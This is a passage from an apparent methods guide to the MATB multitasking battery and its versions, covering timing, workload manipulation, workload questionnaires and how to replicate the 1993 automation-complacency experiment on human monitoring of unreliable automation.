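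Feedback can change how participants monitor. Since version 1.2, OpenMATB has included the original's brief freeze of the pointer after a correct response. It can also sound or show an alarm when a response is overdue, turn the fuel markers red when a tank leaves its range, and display a running performance score. These options are useful for training, but an overdue alarm would defeat the purpose of a complacency study because it alerts participants to failures they are supposed to find themselves.

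Because default time-outs differ as well, researchers should set the value explicitly and report it, even when it is the default.

The controls affect which tasks require the same hand. In USAARL MATB, participants answer the lights with buttons on the joystick and operate the pumps and radios with a mouse. Someone already holding the joystick can respond to a light without moving that hand to another control, which should shorten response times for reasons unrelated to attention. AF-MATB lets the experimenter choose keyboard, mouse or both, and it can replace the arrow keys in the radio task with a number pad. The number pad saves much of the time participants would spend stepping through frequencies, so radio response times from the two methods are not comparable.

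### Timing and links to other equipment

USAARL MATB updates its tasks about 20 times a second on a moderately powerful computer, so it may register an event up to 50 milliseconds late. This hardly matters for a four-second response, where the error is little more than 1%, but it matters more for electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. Researchers often align many short EEG recordings to the same kind of event and average them. If the delays are spread evenly between 0 and 50 milliseconds, their standard deviation is about 14 milliseconds, which is enough to blur the fastest parts of the brain's response.

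OpenMATB updates more often. In the sample log that Cegarra and colleagues provide for version 1.2, updates are about 17 milliseconds apart, which is typical of a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. The script for that session stops all the tasks at 2:30, but in the log the last four commands take effect one update after another, with 50 milliseconds between the first and the last. Events with the same scripted time are therefore not quite simultaneous, and researchers should use the logged times to analyze physiological data.

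In the same log, one column advances by 438 seconds during a scenario that lasts 150 seconds on the program's own clock. A pause during the session would explain the gap. If so, a researcher who aligned another recording, such as eye-tracking data, with the scenario clock would place everything after the pause almost five minutes too early.

MATB-II can produce a similar error without anyone pressing pause because, as Santiago-Espada and colleagues note, its timers stop whenever another program becomes the active window. If eye-tracking software on the same computer opens a message box, MATB-II stops counting while the eye tracker continues. MATB-II records the interruption in its output, so the researcher can correct for it. Running the eye tracker from a second computer avoids the problem.

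Neither NASA version can send signals to other equipment. AF-MATB can send a code at each event through a serial port or a separate digital device. The digital option requires wiring a connector, and the Air Force team offers no technical support for it. Both OpenMATB 1.2 and USAARL MATB work with Lab Streaming Layer, a free system that collects data from several programs and devices on a common timeline. OpenMATB also logs the position of each task on the screen, which makes it easier to work out which task a participant was looking at.

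A light sensor taped to the screen can measure the delay between the program's command to move a pointer and the pointer's movement on the monitor, which a common timeline does not show. AF-MATB users have particular reason to check this delay, because Miller and colleagues warn that slow computers can cause freezing during audio playback and make the recorded event times less reliable.

### Repeating someone else's study

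Cegarra and colleagues built OpenMATB largely because they thought the growing number of MATB versions was making studies hard to repeat. They blamed closed source code, awkward scripts and departures from the original MATB.

TSU-MATB departs from the original MATB by omitting the scheduling window and the display of pump flow, so participants have less information for planning. OpenMATB is closer to the original, and its developers have moved it closer still by correcting the path of the tracking target and the freeze after a correct response. Because of these corrections, the task differs between versions of OpenMATB. A laboratory that repeats a 2021 experiment with version 1.2 may be changing the tracking task without realizing it.

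When the source code is closed, other researchers cannot check it for errors in timing or scoring, and published descriptions are not always a good substitute. For example, Vogl and colleagues write that a tracking score of zero in USAARL MATB represents the edge of the acceptable range, but their printed formula gives zero when the target is exactly at the center. The code would quickly show which is right, but without it, the safest course is to calculate scores from the raw data, which the program also saves.

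OpenMATB removes this obstacle almost completely. But it also lets anyone publish a modified copy under the same name, so a paper that names only OpenMATB does not identify which copy the study used. Researchers should archive the exact code along with the data.

Moving one gauge in a script takes six lines in MATB-II's XML format and one line in OpenMATB. The shorter format is easier to read and to check against a published method. Cegarra and colleagues used it to script a block from the 1993 complacency experiment without changing the program. But researchers still have to type commands by hand and know the names of the settings, and scripts can go out of date. OpenMATB 1.2 describes pumps as on, off or failed, where earlier releases used 1, 0 and −1, and it no longer has a separate module for the pump-flow display. Older scripts that use those numbers or that module would need editing.

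Cegarra and colleagues showed that OpenMATB can reproduce the display and the sequence of events from 1993, but they did not test whether people using it miss as many failures as the original participants did. Detection may also depend on the joystick, the screen size, the instructions, the amount of practice and who takes part, which a script does not control. The most direct test would randomly assign participants to the original program or OpenMATB, with identical malfunctions and time-outs, and compare detection rates. Until someone does this, a different result in OpenMATB could be due to the software rather than an error in the theory being tested.

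### Which version for which study

The best way to repeat an old study is to use the original program, script and settings. For a MATB-II study, this may mean keeping an old Windows computer. The complacency experiments of the 1990s are harder to repeat because they used modified copies of the original MATB. AF-MATB is the easiest substitute because its automation can already miss malfunctions, but it marks each detection with a red light, which is suitable only if the original study had one. OpenMATB takes more preparation but gives researchers more control over such details. Whichever program they use, researchers should compare its display and time-outs with the published method before recruiting participants.

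OpenMATB is the clear choice for adding a new kind of automation, such as software that only warns about a bad gauge or software that explains what it has done. Both require changes to the code, and OpenMATB is the only modern one of the main versions whose code is open. Its tasks are separate modules, so a programmer can add one without rewriting the others. A researcher who cannot program and wants to study how people hand tasks over to automation may do better with USAARL MATB, which has built-in controls for handing them over.

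OpenMATB 1.2 and USAARL MATB are the most convenient versions for physiological recording because they support Lab Streaming Layer. If the study is also about missed automation failures, OpenMATB is the better choice, since it has gauges and a script can make its automation miss gauge failures. AF-MATB is a reasonable alternative for a laboratory whose EEG system already accepts serial triggers. With any of these programs, a short trial recording with a light sensor on the screen will show whether the event markers are accurate enough for the planned analysis.

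## Setting the workload and checking that it was reached

More tasks, more frequent events and harder tracking all raise the task load, but each also changes something else.

Adding a task usually changes workload the most, and it leaves the gauge task unchanged. Participants might monitor the gauges and manage fuel in one condition, then do the same with tracking added, while the malfunctions occur at the same times in both. But each added task changes workload by a large step and can create physical conflicts. In Arnegard's experiments, right-handed students steered with their right hand, so when tracking and the radio ran together they had to set frequencies with their left. Using the weaker hand may have caused some of the slowdown on the radio.

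Changing the rate of events allows smaller steps in workload, such as six radio messages in a block instead of four. Every task is present in every condition, so the experimenter can compare all the scores. This method works well for the radio and fuel tasks but poorly for the gauges, as explained below.

Making the tracking task harder adds workload without adding events. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this for the US Navy with 12 volunteers, who steered a target driven by a mixture of waves. The fastest wave ran at 0.016, 0.064 or 0.112 cycles per second. Tracking error rose with this frequency for both mouse and joystick users. The team chose the middle setting for later work because it left room to make the task easier or harder.

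The disadvantage of harder tracking is that participants look away from it less. Ngo, Rauffet and Banks (2022), in *Exploring Multitasking Performance and Fatigue with the MATB-II*, report an eye-tracking experiment in which participants switched between tasks less often when tracking was difficult. They would then miss more of what the gauges show, whether or not they trusted the automation. This is one reason a complacency study also needs participants who monitor the gauges by hand at the same load.

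### Why the malfunctions should stay the same

Adding gauge malfunctions would also make participants busier, but it would change what a complacency study measures. Suppose a script has 4 malfunctions in a low-load block and 20 in a high-load block, and the automation catches 75% of them in both. Participants then face one automation failure under low load and five under high load. With five, they have more chances to learn that the automation is fallible, and people generally detect frequent signals better than rare ones. Detection could therefore improve under high load, even if being busy makes monitoring worse.

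A recent experiment shows this pattern, although it was not about automation. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) tested 72 students on OpenMATB 1.3.0 at three levels of load. Each student did three 2-minute blocks and then three 8-minute blocks, with 12 students assigned to each of six orders. Higher load meant more abnormal gauges and lights, a smaller tracking target, more radio messages and faster fuel loss. In the longer blocks, as load increased, students rated their workload higher and their tracking and fuel scores fell. However, monitoring accuracy rose by about half a standard deviation from low to moderate load and then stayed level, while radio accuracy rose with each increase in load. Students also responded more slowly to both monitoring events and radio messages as load increased.

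The students may have paid more attention when there was more to do, but the scoring method alone could explain some of the gain. Sale and colleagues subtracted false alarms from correct responses and divided the result by the number of events. Suppose a participant always catches 80% of malfunctions and makes two false alarms per block. With 10 malfunctions the score is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 60%. With 40 it is (32 − 2) ÷ 40, or 75%, although the participant is no better at monitoring.

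The tracking score has the opposite problem. It was the share of time the cursor spent inside the target, and the target shrank as load rose. A cursor 30 pixels from the center is inside a target with a 40-pixel radius but outside one with a 20-pixel radius, so the score would fall even if the student steered just as well. RMS error, which doesn't depend on the size of the target, would be a better check.

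For complacency research, the malfunctions should be identical in number, timing and size at every level of workload, and the automation should miss the same ones. The extra load should come from the tracking, radio or fuel tank tasks.

Arnegard meant to hold monitoring constant at eight gauge and eight light signals in every eight minutes, but in the printed script the green light goes out four times in each of the easiest periods and only twice in each of the hardest. Students missed 12% of the green-light signals under low load and 8% under high load. The number missed per period differs about threefold (0.47 against 0.16), but this overstates the evidence that an easy session makes people inattentive, because the low-load periods had twice as many of these signals. Counting each type of event in each condition before testing anyone would catch this mismatch.

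### What the validation experiments found

Arnegard ran three experiments to establish what the battery measures. In the first, 40 students each did one task for 24 minutes, with ten students per task. Tracking stopped improving after about 12 minutes, and nobody missed a radio message. These results gave a baseline for each task done alone.

The second experiment tested whether four combinations of tasks produced four different levels of workload. Sixteen graduate students did a 64-minute session divided into eight equal periods. The lowest level combined monitoring and fuel management. The two middle levels added either the radio or tracking, and the highest included all four tasks. Students rated their workload twice in each period, and the average rating was different at each level.

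That result is the main evidence that adding tasks raises workload, but the statistical test was too lenient. Each student supplied 16 of the 256 ratings, and the test treated them as more independent than they were. The overall effect was so large (F = 103.62) that a stricter test would almost certainly find it too, but such a test is less certain to separate every neighboring pair of levels. The results for fuel are also unclear, because the text describes the rise in fuel error as not significant while the appendix table marks it as significant.

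The third experiment, the main study of 24 students, shows how the same four levels affected performance. The figures below are averages over all four sessions. The percentages are Arnegard's average number of misses divided by the number of signals in the printed script.

| | Monitoring and fuel | With radio | With tracking | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge malfunctions missed | 10.3% | 12.5% | 13.9% | 14.8% |
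| Green-light signals missed | 11.8% | 4.3% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Pump switches per 8 minutes | 57 | 53 | 34 | 35 |
| RMS tracking error, in pixels | – | – | 32.3 | 36.1 |
| Radio response time, in seconds | – | 2.2 | – | 3.2 |

Students missed more gauges when they also had to track. They responded to the monitoring signals most slowly at the lowest load, which Arnegard had not expected. With no target to steer, they adjusted the pumps far more often, so they may have been looking at the opposite corner of the screen from the lights and gauges. People use spare time to manage fuel, so a condition with few tasks does not necessarily leave them free to monitor.

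Practice affected the rate of missed gauge malfunctions more than load did. Across the four load levels, students missed about 20% of malfunctions in the first session and 8% in the last. That 12-point drop compares with a difference of less than five points between the lowest and highest load. Students had practiced each task for only four minutes before the experiment, and never together, so they did much of their learning during it. In a study where everyone does the low-load condition first, practice could easily cancel or reverse the effect of load.

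In a smaller experiment within the Navy-funded work, Parasuraman and colleagues compared task combinations more systematically. Eight students did tracking, monitoring and fuel management alone, in each possible pair, and all together, for ten minutes each. Half worked up from single tasks to the full set, and half did the reverse. The instructions gave every task equal priority.

Tracking error rose by 134 units when monitoring was added and by 205 when fuel management was added. Adding both raised it by 206, so the third task made hardly any difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that students were protecting their tracking at the expense of other tasks. Monitoring fits that account, because responses slowed by about 1.5 seconds with tracking, 1.75 with fuel management and roughly 3.2 with both. (The printed table gives 1.67 seconds for the last comparison, which does not agree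 with the other differences in the same table.)

Students' detection rate changed much less. It was close to 100% when they only monitored and above 93% when they had one other task, and the differences between conditions were not significant. A researcher who looked only at detection might have concluded that the extra tasks added no load, because detection is a less sensitive check than response time when people catch nearly every malfunction.

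Fuel error was an unreliable check on workload in this experiment. It varied enormously from student to student, and those who started with single tasks did very badly on fuel at first, probably because they had not practiced enough. Performance on the other tasks still got worse when fuel management was added, so fuel management can be a good way to add workload even when fuel error does not measure that workload well.

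### Asking participants with the NASA Task Load Index

Performance scores don't measure how hard people worked to achieve them, so in most studies researchers also ask the participants. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of the papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024.

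Participants rate six things:

- mental demand: how much thinking and attention the task took
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt
- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

In the battery, each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Five run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high number always means a worse experience. Some studies reword the performance item. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of a robot that helps people with dementia take medication, asked participants how successful they had been, on a scale from low to high. Researchers who use that wording have to reverse the answers before averaging, or greater success will raise the workload score.

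The original method gives more weight to the scales that matter most to each person. The participant sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the participant picked it:

weighted score = Σ(weight × rating) ÷ 15

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and simply average the six ratings, which gives the raw TLX. The raw and weighted scores can differ considerably. If a participant rates temporal demand 80, mental demand 70, effort 60, performance 40, frustration 30 and physical demand 20, the raw score is 50. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, the weighted score is about 65. Either score is acceptable for comparing conditions within a study, provided the paper states which one it used.

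The separate scales are worth reporting too. *Searching Through Complex Worlds* (2026), an experiment on visual search in mixed reality, found that a second task raised all six. In one condition, effort rose by 28 points and mental demand by 23, while physical demand rose by 12. If making the MATB's tracking task harder mostly raised physical demand and frustration, the experimenter might have made the joystick more frustrating to use without adding much mental work.

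Pausing the tasks for the workload questionnaire keeps the ratings fresh, but it also gives participants a rest. In the original battery, a script command replaces the tasks with the rating screen, and everything stops until the participant finishes or time runs out, so participants don't have to answer while steering. Arnegard's second experiment had 16 of these pauses in 64 minutes. That may be harmless in a test of whether four levels of load feel different, but in a study of how monitoring declines over time, the pauses could restore the attention whose loss the researcher wants to measure. They also remind participants that someone is interested in how they are coping.

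In complacency experiments, it is better to collect workload ratings at the end of each block, as Sale and colleagues did. Participants then have to summarize ten minutes from memory, and the last few minutes may influence the rating too much, but monitoring is not interrupted. Each rating should cover only one level of load. In her third experiment, Arnegard collected one rating per session, after students had worked at all four levels, so those ratings cannot show whether the levels still felt different.

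If a mid-block rating is essential, one question may be enough. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites work suggesting that a single scale gives a good estimate of a person's workload. Asking one question would also shorten the pause. Researchers who use the full rating screen should check for participants who click straight through it, because the pointer starts at 50 and an untouched scale looks like a moderate rating.

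A camera might eventually remove the need for pauses. Sale and colleagues filmed their students' faces with a webcam and trained software to identify the level of load from movements of the head, eyes and mouth. With students who were not in the training data, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 51% for software that used task scores and 33% for guessing. The figures were higher, at 85% for video and 55% for task scores, when the team divided one-minute stretches at random between training and testing. However, these stretches overlapped by half, so the test material often included parts of the training material.

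It may also have recognized the tasks rather than the effort. Students answered the radio aloud and had more messages to answer at high load, so their mouths moved more. A camera could detect that even if the students found the extra messages easy. For now, a questionnaire after each block is simpler and easier to interpret.

### Combining the tasks into one score

With four tasks and several measures for each, it is tempting to calculate one number for overall performance. The usual method is to convert each measure to a standard score:

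standard score = (participant's score − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The researcher reverses the sign for measures such as tracking error, where a high number is bad, and then adds or averages the results. *Operational testing of a figure of merit for overall task performance*, a NASA study, tried this method on the battery. Twelve people did a 20-minute trial at each of three levels of load and filled in the NASA-TLX at minutes 6, 12 and 18. The proportion that each task contributed to the overall figure changed as load increased. The method can therefore measure how much performance on the other tasks drops when a person keeps one task steady.

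Researchers should standardize scores using the mean and standard deviation from all the conditions together, or from a separate baseline. If they standardize each level of load separately, every level averages zero and the effect of load disappears.

A combined score can be useful for studying overall effort. Bracken, Endsley and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance*, measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain while people worked at three levels of difficulty. A score that balanced all the tasks was strongly related to brain activity, while scores for single tasks were related weakly or not at all. As difficulty rose, participants ignored more signals, fairly evenly across the tasks. They might be neglecting any one task at a given moment, so no single-task score followed their effort closely.

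Another approach borrows from information theory, which measures events in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1 ÷ p) bits, so a malfunction that is equally likely to affect any of four gauges carries 2 bits about which gauge it is. Throughput is the amount of information that a person handles correctly in a given time. With a weight w for the importance of each task, a simple version is:

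weighted throughput = Σ(wᵢ × bits handled correctly in task i) ÷ time

In *A human–machine interaction strategy function*, Phillips, Kinsler and colleagues (2013) used throughput and weighting to describe how people divide their work on the battery, which they treated as five tasks. They compared 32 people who had no information about priorities with 35 who knew the weight of each task. In their model, the two groups used different strategies. This is a good argument for telling participants how much each task counts. Otherwise, a low score on one task may only mean that participants gave it less weight than the researcher did.

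Throughput can be higher even when the detection rate is worse. A participant who catches all 10 gauge malfunctions in a block handles 20 bits, while one who catches 15 out of 20 handles 30 bits.

For complacency research, any composite score has a more basic weakness, because good performance on one task can offset poor performance on another. Suppose tracking error averages 30 pixels with a standard deviation of 5, and the detection rate averages 70% with a standard deviation of 20 points.

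| | Tracking error | Standard score | Detection rate | Standard score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25 pixels | +1 | 50% | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 35 pixels | −1 | 90% | +1 | 0 |

A composite score can supplement the individual task scores, but the detection rate has to be reported on its own because a composite can hide differences between tasks. If Ana steers well but misses half of the automation failures, and Ben catches nearly all of them but steers poorly, their composite scores can be identical. Something similar happened within Arnegard's monitoring task. Students missed more gauges but fewer green lights at high load, so total misses barely changed, from about 1.3 per period at the lowest load to 1.4 at the highest.

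### Signs that the manipulation failed

Sometimes workload ratings rise but performance stays the same. Participants may have worked harder to keep their scores steady, in which case the manipulation succeeded and the ratings are the better evidence. But the scores may also have already been near their limit, as with detection in the Navy-funded experiment, or participants may have realized which condition was supposed to be hard and rated it accordingly. Response times help to separate these explanations. If participants respond as quickly, track as accurately and manage fuel as well as before, the extra load was probably too small to compete with monitoring, and a pilot study should test a larger increase.

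Practice can also remove an initial difference between workload levels. In Arnegard's third experiment, the average workload rating fell from 55 in the first session to 46 in the fourth, with the same script throughout. The gap in gauge misses between the lowest and highest load shrank only from about 4.7 to 3.6 percentage points, but the effect of a weaker manipulation might not last. Researchers should compare the levels in the first and last blocks separately, since an average over the whole session can hide the change. Letting participants practice all the tasks together until their scores level off also helps. Sale and colleagues required 80% accuracy before students could continue, though meeting a fixed standard doesn't guarantee that people have stopped improving.

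The most serious failure is when a participant gives up on a task. Someone who lets go of the joystick in the four-task condition is doing only three tasks, and may monitor the gauges very well as a result. Group averages can hide this. Arnegard found that few students followed the average pattern, and that most kept at least one task steady or improved on it as load rose. Researchers should therefore plot each participant's scores on every task over time and look for long stretches without joystick movement, pump changes or radio replies. They should decide before the experiment how long a stretch counts as giving up, and report the results with and without the participants who gave up.

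## Running the standard complacency experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed the same with automation whose reliability kept changing. The experiment became the model for later complacency studies. A researcher can repeat it largely from the procedure Parasuraman and colleagues described a year earlier in a report for the US Navy.

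### Tasks, training and instructions

The participant tracks a target, manages fuel and monitors the four gauges, with no radio task. A mixture of waves moves the tracking target, and the fastest wave runs at 0.064 cycles per second, or about one cycle every 16 seconds. This was the middle speed in Parasuraman and colleagues' earlier tests of tracking difficulty, but it matches the original MATB's high difficulty, not its medium one. A laboratory that leaves tracking on medium therefore gives its participants a slower target than the first participants had, and probably more time to look at the gauges. In the fuel task, a pump occasionally fails for 60 seconds.

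The experimenter first trains participants on all three tasks, then gives them ten minutes of practice with every task under manual control. Participants are asked to divide their attention equally among the tasks, and afterwards the experimenter tells them how well they did on each one. The practice also provides a baseline by showing whether the groups were equally good at spotting shifted pointers before the automation started.

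The experimenter then tells participants that software will now monitor the gauges, so they should concentrate on tracking and fuel. The experimenter also warns them that the automation is not completely reliable and that they must supervise it and correct whatever it misses. All participants get the same instructions, whichever kind of automation they will use. A replication should include both the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks and the instruction to supervise the automation, although the first may limit what a missed failure can prove.

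### What happens in a malfunction

Each malfunction starts with one pointer shifting away from the middle of its gauge. What happens next depends on whether the script has the automation detect it.

| | Automation catches it | Automation misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lights above the gauges | The red light comes on | The green "OK" light stays on |
| Response keys | Disabled | Working |
| What corrects the gauge | The software, in 4 seconds | The participant, by pressing the key for that gauge |
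| If the participant does nothing | No effect | The gauge resets 10 seconds after the shift, and the failure counts as a miss |

A correct key press brings the same brief freeze of the pointer as in the original MATB.

Participants have to respond to the lights in the ordinary battery, but in this experiment the lights only show what the automation is doing. The red light should come on as soon as the pointer shifts. If it came on two or three seconds later, a participant who noticed the shift might reasonably wait to see whether the software would correct it, and response times would then include that wait.

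Disabling the keys prevents participants from getting credit for malfunctions that the automation has already caught, but it requires the script to space events carefully. If the automation catches a malfunction on gauge 1 and misses one on gauge 3 a second later, disabling all four keys for the full 4 seconds leaves the participant only 7 seconds to correct gauge 3 instead of 10. This would happen more often at high reliability, where the keys are disabled for 56 seconds of each block, compared with 36 at low reliability. The malfunctions can be spaced far enough apart to avoid this, since 16 in ten minutes are 37.5 seconds apart on average.

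### Blocks, sessions and groups

Every 10-minute block has 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times, four on each gauge. Half shift the gauge's reading up and half shift it down. At high reliability the automation catches 14 of the 16 (87.5%) and leaves two for the participant. At low reliability it catches nine (56.25%) and leaves seven.

The 16 malfunctions are split equally among the gauges, but the automation failures among them cannot be. Two failures can involve at most two gauges. The researcher should therefore rotate the failures among the gauges from block to block, or participants may learn that they need to watch only one or two gauges.

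Participants complete four sessions, each with three blocks and no break between blocks, for two hours in all. In the version for the Navy, the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes (blocks 11 and 12) to simulate a catastrophic failure, so participants had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each of those blocks themselves.

| Group | Automation failures in successive blocks | Total in blocks 1 to 10 |
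|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7, 7, 7, 7 ... | 70 |
| Variable, starting low | 7, 2, 7, 2 ... | 45 |
| Variable, starting high | 2, 7, 2, 7 ... | 45 |

The two constant groups together average 45 failures, the same as the variable groups, so average reliability is about 72% in both conditions. The only planned difference is whether reliability changes from block to block. If an experiment compared variable automation with the constant high group alone, the conditions would also differ in average reliability.

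An odd number of blocks per session makes it easy to get the alternation of reliability wrong. If reliability keeps alternating across the breaks, a participant who starts low has low, high, low in the first session and high, low, high in the second. If the researcher reuses the first session's script, that participant has two low blocks in every session and encounters 55 failures in the first ten blocks instead of 45.

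*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) gives a useful short summary of the 1993 design, including the random assignment of participants to constant low, constant high or variable reliability. But it defines reliability as the percentage of automation failures that the system corrected, when it should be the percentage of malfunctions that it corrected.

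### Writing the script

The developers of OpenMATB published a script for one low-reliability block of this experiment. These three lines start the gauge task, shift one pointer and stop the task:

```
0:00:00;sysmon;start
0:00:34;sysmon;scales-1-failure;down
0:10:00;sysmon;stop
```

Semicolons separate the fields. The first field is the time in hours, minutes and seconds, and the second is the task ("sysmon" is system monitoring). In the middle line, "scales-1-failure" refers to the first gauge and "down" is the direction of the shift, so the pointer on gauge 1 moves to the lower part of its scale 34 seconds into the block. Here "failure" means a gauge malfunction, which the automation may still detect.

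A full block needs 16 lines like the middle one. Switching the automation off and on around a malfunction, so that the software misses it, would look like this in the same format:

```
# the automation misses this one
0:00:33;sysmon;automaticsolver;False
0:00:34;sysmon;scales-1-failure;down
0:00:45;sysmon;automaticsolver;True
```

OpenMATB ignores lines that begin with a hash, so experimenters can use them to note which malfunctions are automation failures. A low-reliability block has seven groups like this one and nine malfunctions without the switching lines. Removing the switching lines from five of the seven groups makes it a high-reliability block with the same malfunctions at the same times. Participants should not get the same sequence in all 12 blocks, because they could learn it.

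The three blocks of a session run without a break, so they are best written as one 30-minute script. The shift at 0:00:34 would be at 0:10:34 in the second block, and the stop command would move to 0:30:00. Durations are in milliseconds, so a 10-second time-out is entered as 10000. Entering 10 would make each malfunction last a hundredth of a second, too short for anyone to detect.

The lines above do not set the red light, the 4-second reset or the disabled keys, so the researcher has to check on screen that all three work. The researcher can test the rest by running the task with nobody at the keyboard. The log should then contain exactly seven misses for each low-reliability block and two for each high-reliability block.

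The researcher should choose the automation failures in advance instead of having the program select them at random. A program that catches each malfunction with a probability of 56.25% will miss seven per block on average, but the number in a given block could easily range from three to eleven. At 87.5%, about one block in eight would have no automation failures. Reliability would then vary in the constant condition too, and the experiment would no longer compare constant with variable reliability.

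### What the experiments found

According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, participants detected about 33% of automation failures when reliability was constant and 82% when it was variable. One low-reliability block and one high-reliability block contain nine failures in total, so participants would catch about three with constant reliability and seven with variable. The review gives low reliability as 52%, but the automation handled nine of 16 malfunctions at that level, which is 56.25%, and no whole number out of 16 would give 52%.

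In the Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the first block (F = 2.67) but a significant one in each of the other 11 (p < .01). The variable group passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group stayed low. The 1993 abstract reports that the effect began at about 20 minutes, which is roughly consistent with this. For calculating effect sizes, it matters that the Navy tests have 40 error degrees of freedom. A simple comparison of two groups totaling 24 people would have 22, so the analysis probably pooled the variation across blocks.

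When the automation stopped working in block 11, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group. This may be the most informative comparison in the experiment, because both groups now had to handle the same 16 malfunctions per block without help and differed only in their experience during the previous 100 minutes.

The Navy report also scores the participant and the software together, and variable reliability did better on this measure too. The averages in the 2010 review show how this can happen. If participants catch 33% of the malfunctions that constant high-reliability automation misses, the two together correct about 92% of all malfunctions. With variable automation, the software catches fewer, but participants catch 82% of what it misses, so together they correct about 95%. Software that caught 99% of malfunctions would do better than either combination with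 nobody watching, so this is hardly a reason to make good automation worse. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even if reliability had been between 99% and 100%, but they did not test automation that good.

In the second of the 1993 experiments, participants had only the gauges to supervise. They caught nearly all the automation failures, whether reliability was constant or variable. They could evidently see the shifted pointers, so poor eyesight or a badly designed gauge cannot explain the misses in the first experiment. The lack of a difference between constant and variable reliability is weaker evidence, because when people catch nearly everything, one group has little room to do better than another.

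This result supports the idea that Thackray and Touchstone found so little because their students had no other task. According to Prinzel, the 1993 team also thought that the earlier experiment had been too short. That explanation is less convincing, because the earlier experiment lasted two hours and the effect on the battery appeared within about 20 minutes.

### Which participants belong to which study

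Three publications from this group report the same contrast, and their participant counts are easy to mix up. The Navy report had 24 adults aged 19 to 43, and the 1993 abstract had 40 participants across two experiments. In *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh (1993) had 24 non-pilots do the three tasks and also found fewer detections with constant reliability.

The matching design suggests that the 24 people in the Navy report are the ones in the first 1993 experiment, in which case 16 took part in the second. Singh's 24 non-pilots could also be the same people. A meta-analysis that treated the three publications as independent would count 88 participants when there may have been only 40, so anyone combining them should first try to find out how far the samples overlap.

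Singh also examined whether some people are more prone to missing failures. Participants completed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency toward complacency with automation. Among high scorers, higher scores were modestly correlated with lower detection rates (r = −.42), but the group was very small. If half the sample counted as high scorers, the 95% interval would run from about −.80 to +.20. In the constant condition, participants who felt more energetic at the time detected more failures at first, while introversion made no difference. With groups this small, random assignment can easily put most of the energetic people in one condition, so it helps to ask participants how alert they feel before they start.

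### Why the authors thought it was complacency

Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an impression of something on first meeting it, when there is no reason to think hard about it, and each later encounter of the same kind strengthens the impression. Langer thought this was most likely with routine, repetition and very high or very low workload, all of which can occur in an automated cockpit.

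According to this idea, participants using the battery with constant automation soon form a settled impression of it and stop checking. Those with variable automation keep seeing evidence that does not fit, so they remain more open-minded. The two groups should therefore start out equal and gradually diverge, which is roughly what happened. The constant group's incomplete recovery in blocks 11 and 12 also fits, since a settled impression should take time to change.

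However, the Navy report's evidence for the commitment is indirect. It consists of detection rates, and a simpler explanation would predict much the same pattern. A change in how often the red light comes on may draw attention to the gauges every ten minutes, whatever the participant believes about the automation. Asking participants after each block how many malfunctions they thought the software had missed would help separate the two explanations, though the question might make them more watchful.

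Parasuraman and colleagues argue in more detail against other explanations. One is signal rate, the possibility that variable automation might have helped simply by giving participants more failures to find. If so, the constant low group, with seven failures per block, should have done better than the constant high group, with two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, which they called somewhat surprising. But each group probably had only about six people, and two failures per block is a very coarse measure, so they could have missed a real difference. A better argument against the signal-rate explanation is that the constant and variable conditions had the same number of failures on average.

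It is still odd that people did not watch more closely when the automation missed seven of 16 malfunctions. One possible reason is that they never saw most of the misses, because the gauges reset without a message. Someone who catches a third of the failures in a low-reliability block sees nine red lights and two or three failures, so the automation appears about 80% reliable. People who monitored poorly could therefore have missed the evidence that they needed to watch more closely.

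A speed-accuracy trade-off, in which people make fewer mistakes by taking longer, does not explain why the variable group detected more failures. If that group had looked at each gauge for longer before deciding, it should have responded more slowly, but reliability had no effect on response times. Those times cover only the failures that participants caught. Including the misses would make the constant group look slower, so it gained no speed in exchange for its lower accuracy.

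The variable group could also have been better at the task from the start, but both groups detected most malfunctions during manual practice, at similar rates. Or it could have neglected tracking and fuel to watch the gauges, but the groups' scores on those tasks did not differ significantly. The tracking result is more useful than the fuel result because fuel error varied so much between people in another experiment in the same report that even a fairly large difference might not have been significant.

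Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that they had the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Their results are good evidence that constant reliability made detection worse when participants had other work to do. Whether this should be called complacency depends on how often participants should have been looking at the gauges, which the experiment did not establish.

### What a repeat has to keep the same

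Most of the settings below that seem minor could raise or lower the detection rate by themselves. A researcher may have good reason to change one, but might also change it by accident, for example by accepting a program's default, and then wrongly attribute the result to the participants.

| Choice | In the original procedure | What an unnoticed change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual tasks | Tracking and fuel, no radio | Dropping one frees time for the gauges and may remove the effect; adding the radio raises the load |
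| Tracking speed | Fastest wave at 0.064 cycles per second | A slower target lets participants look away for longer |
| Malfunctions | 16 per block in every group | Different numbers mix the effect of reliability with that of signal rate |
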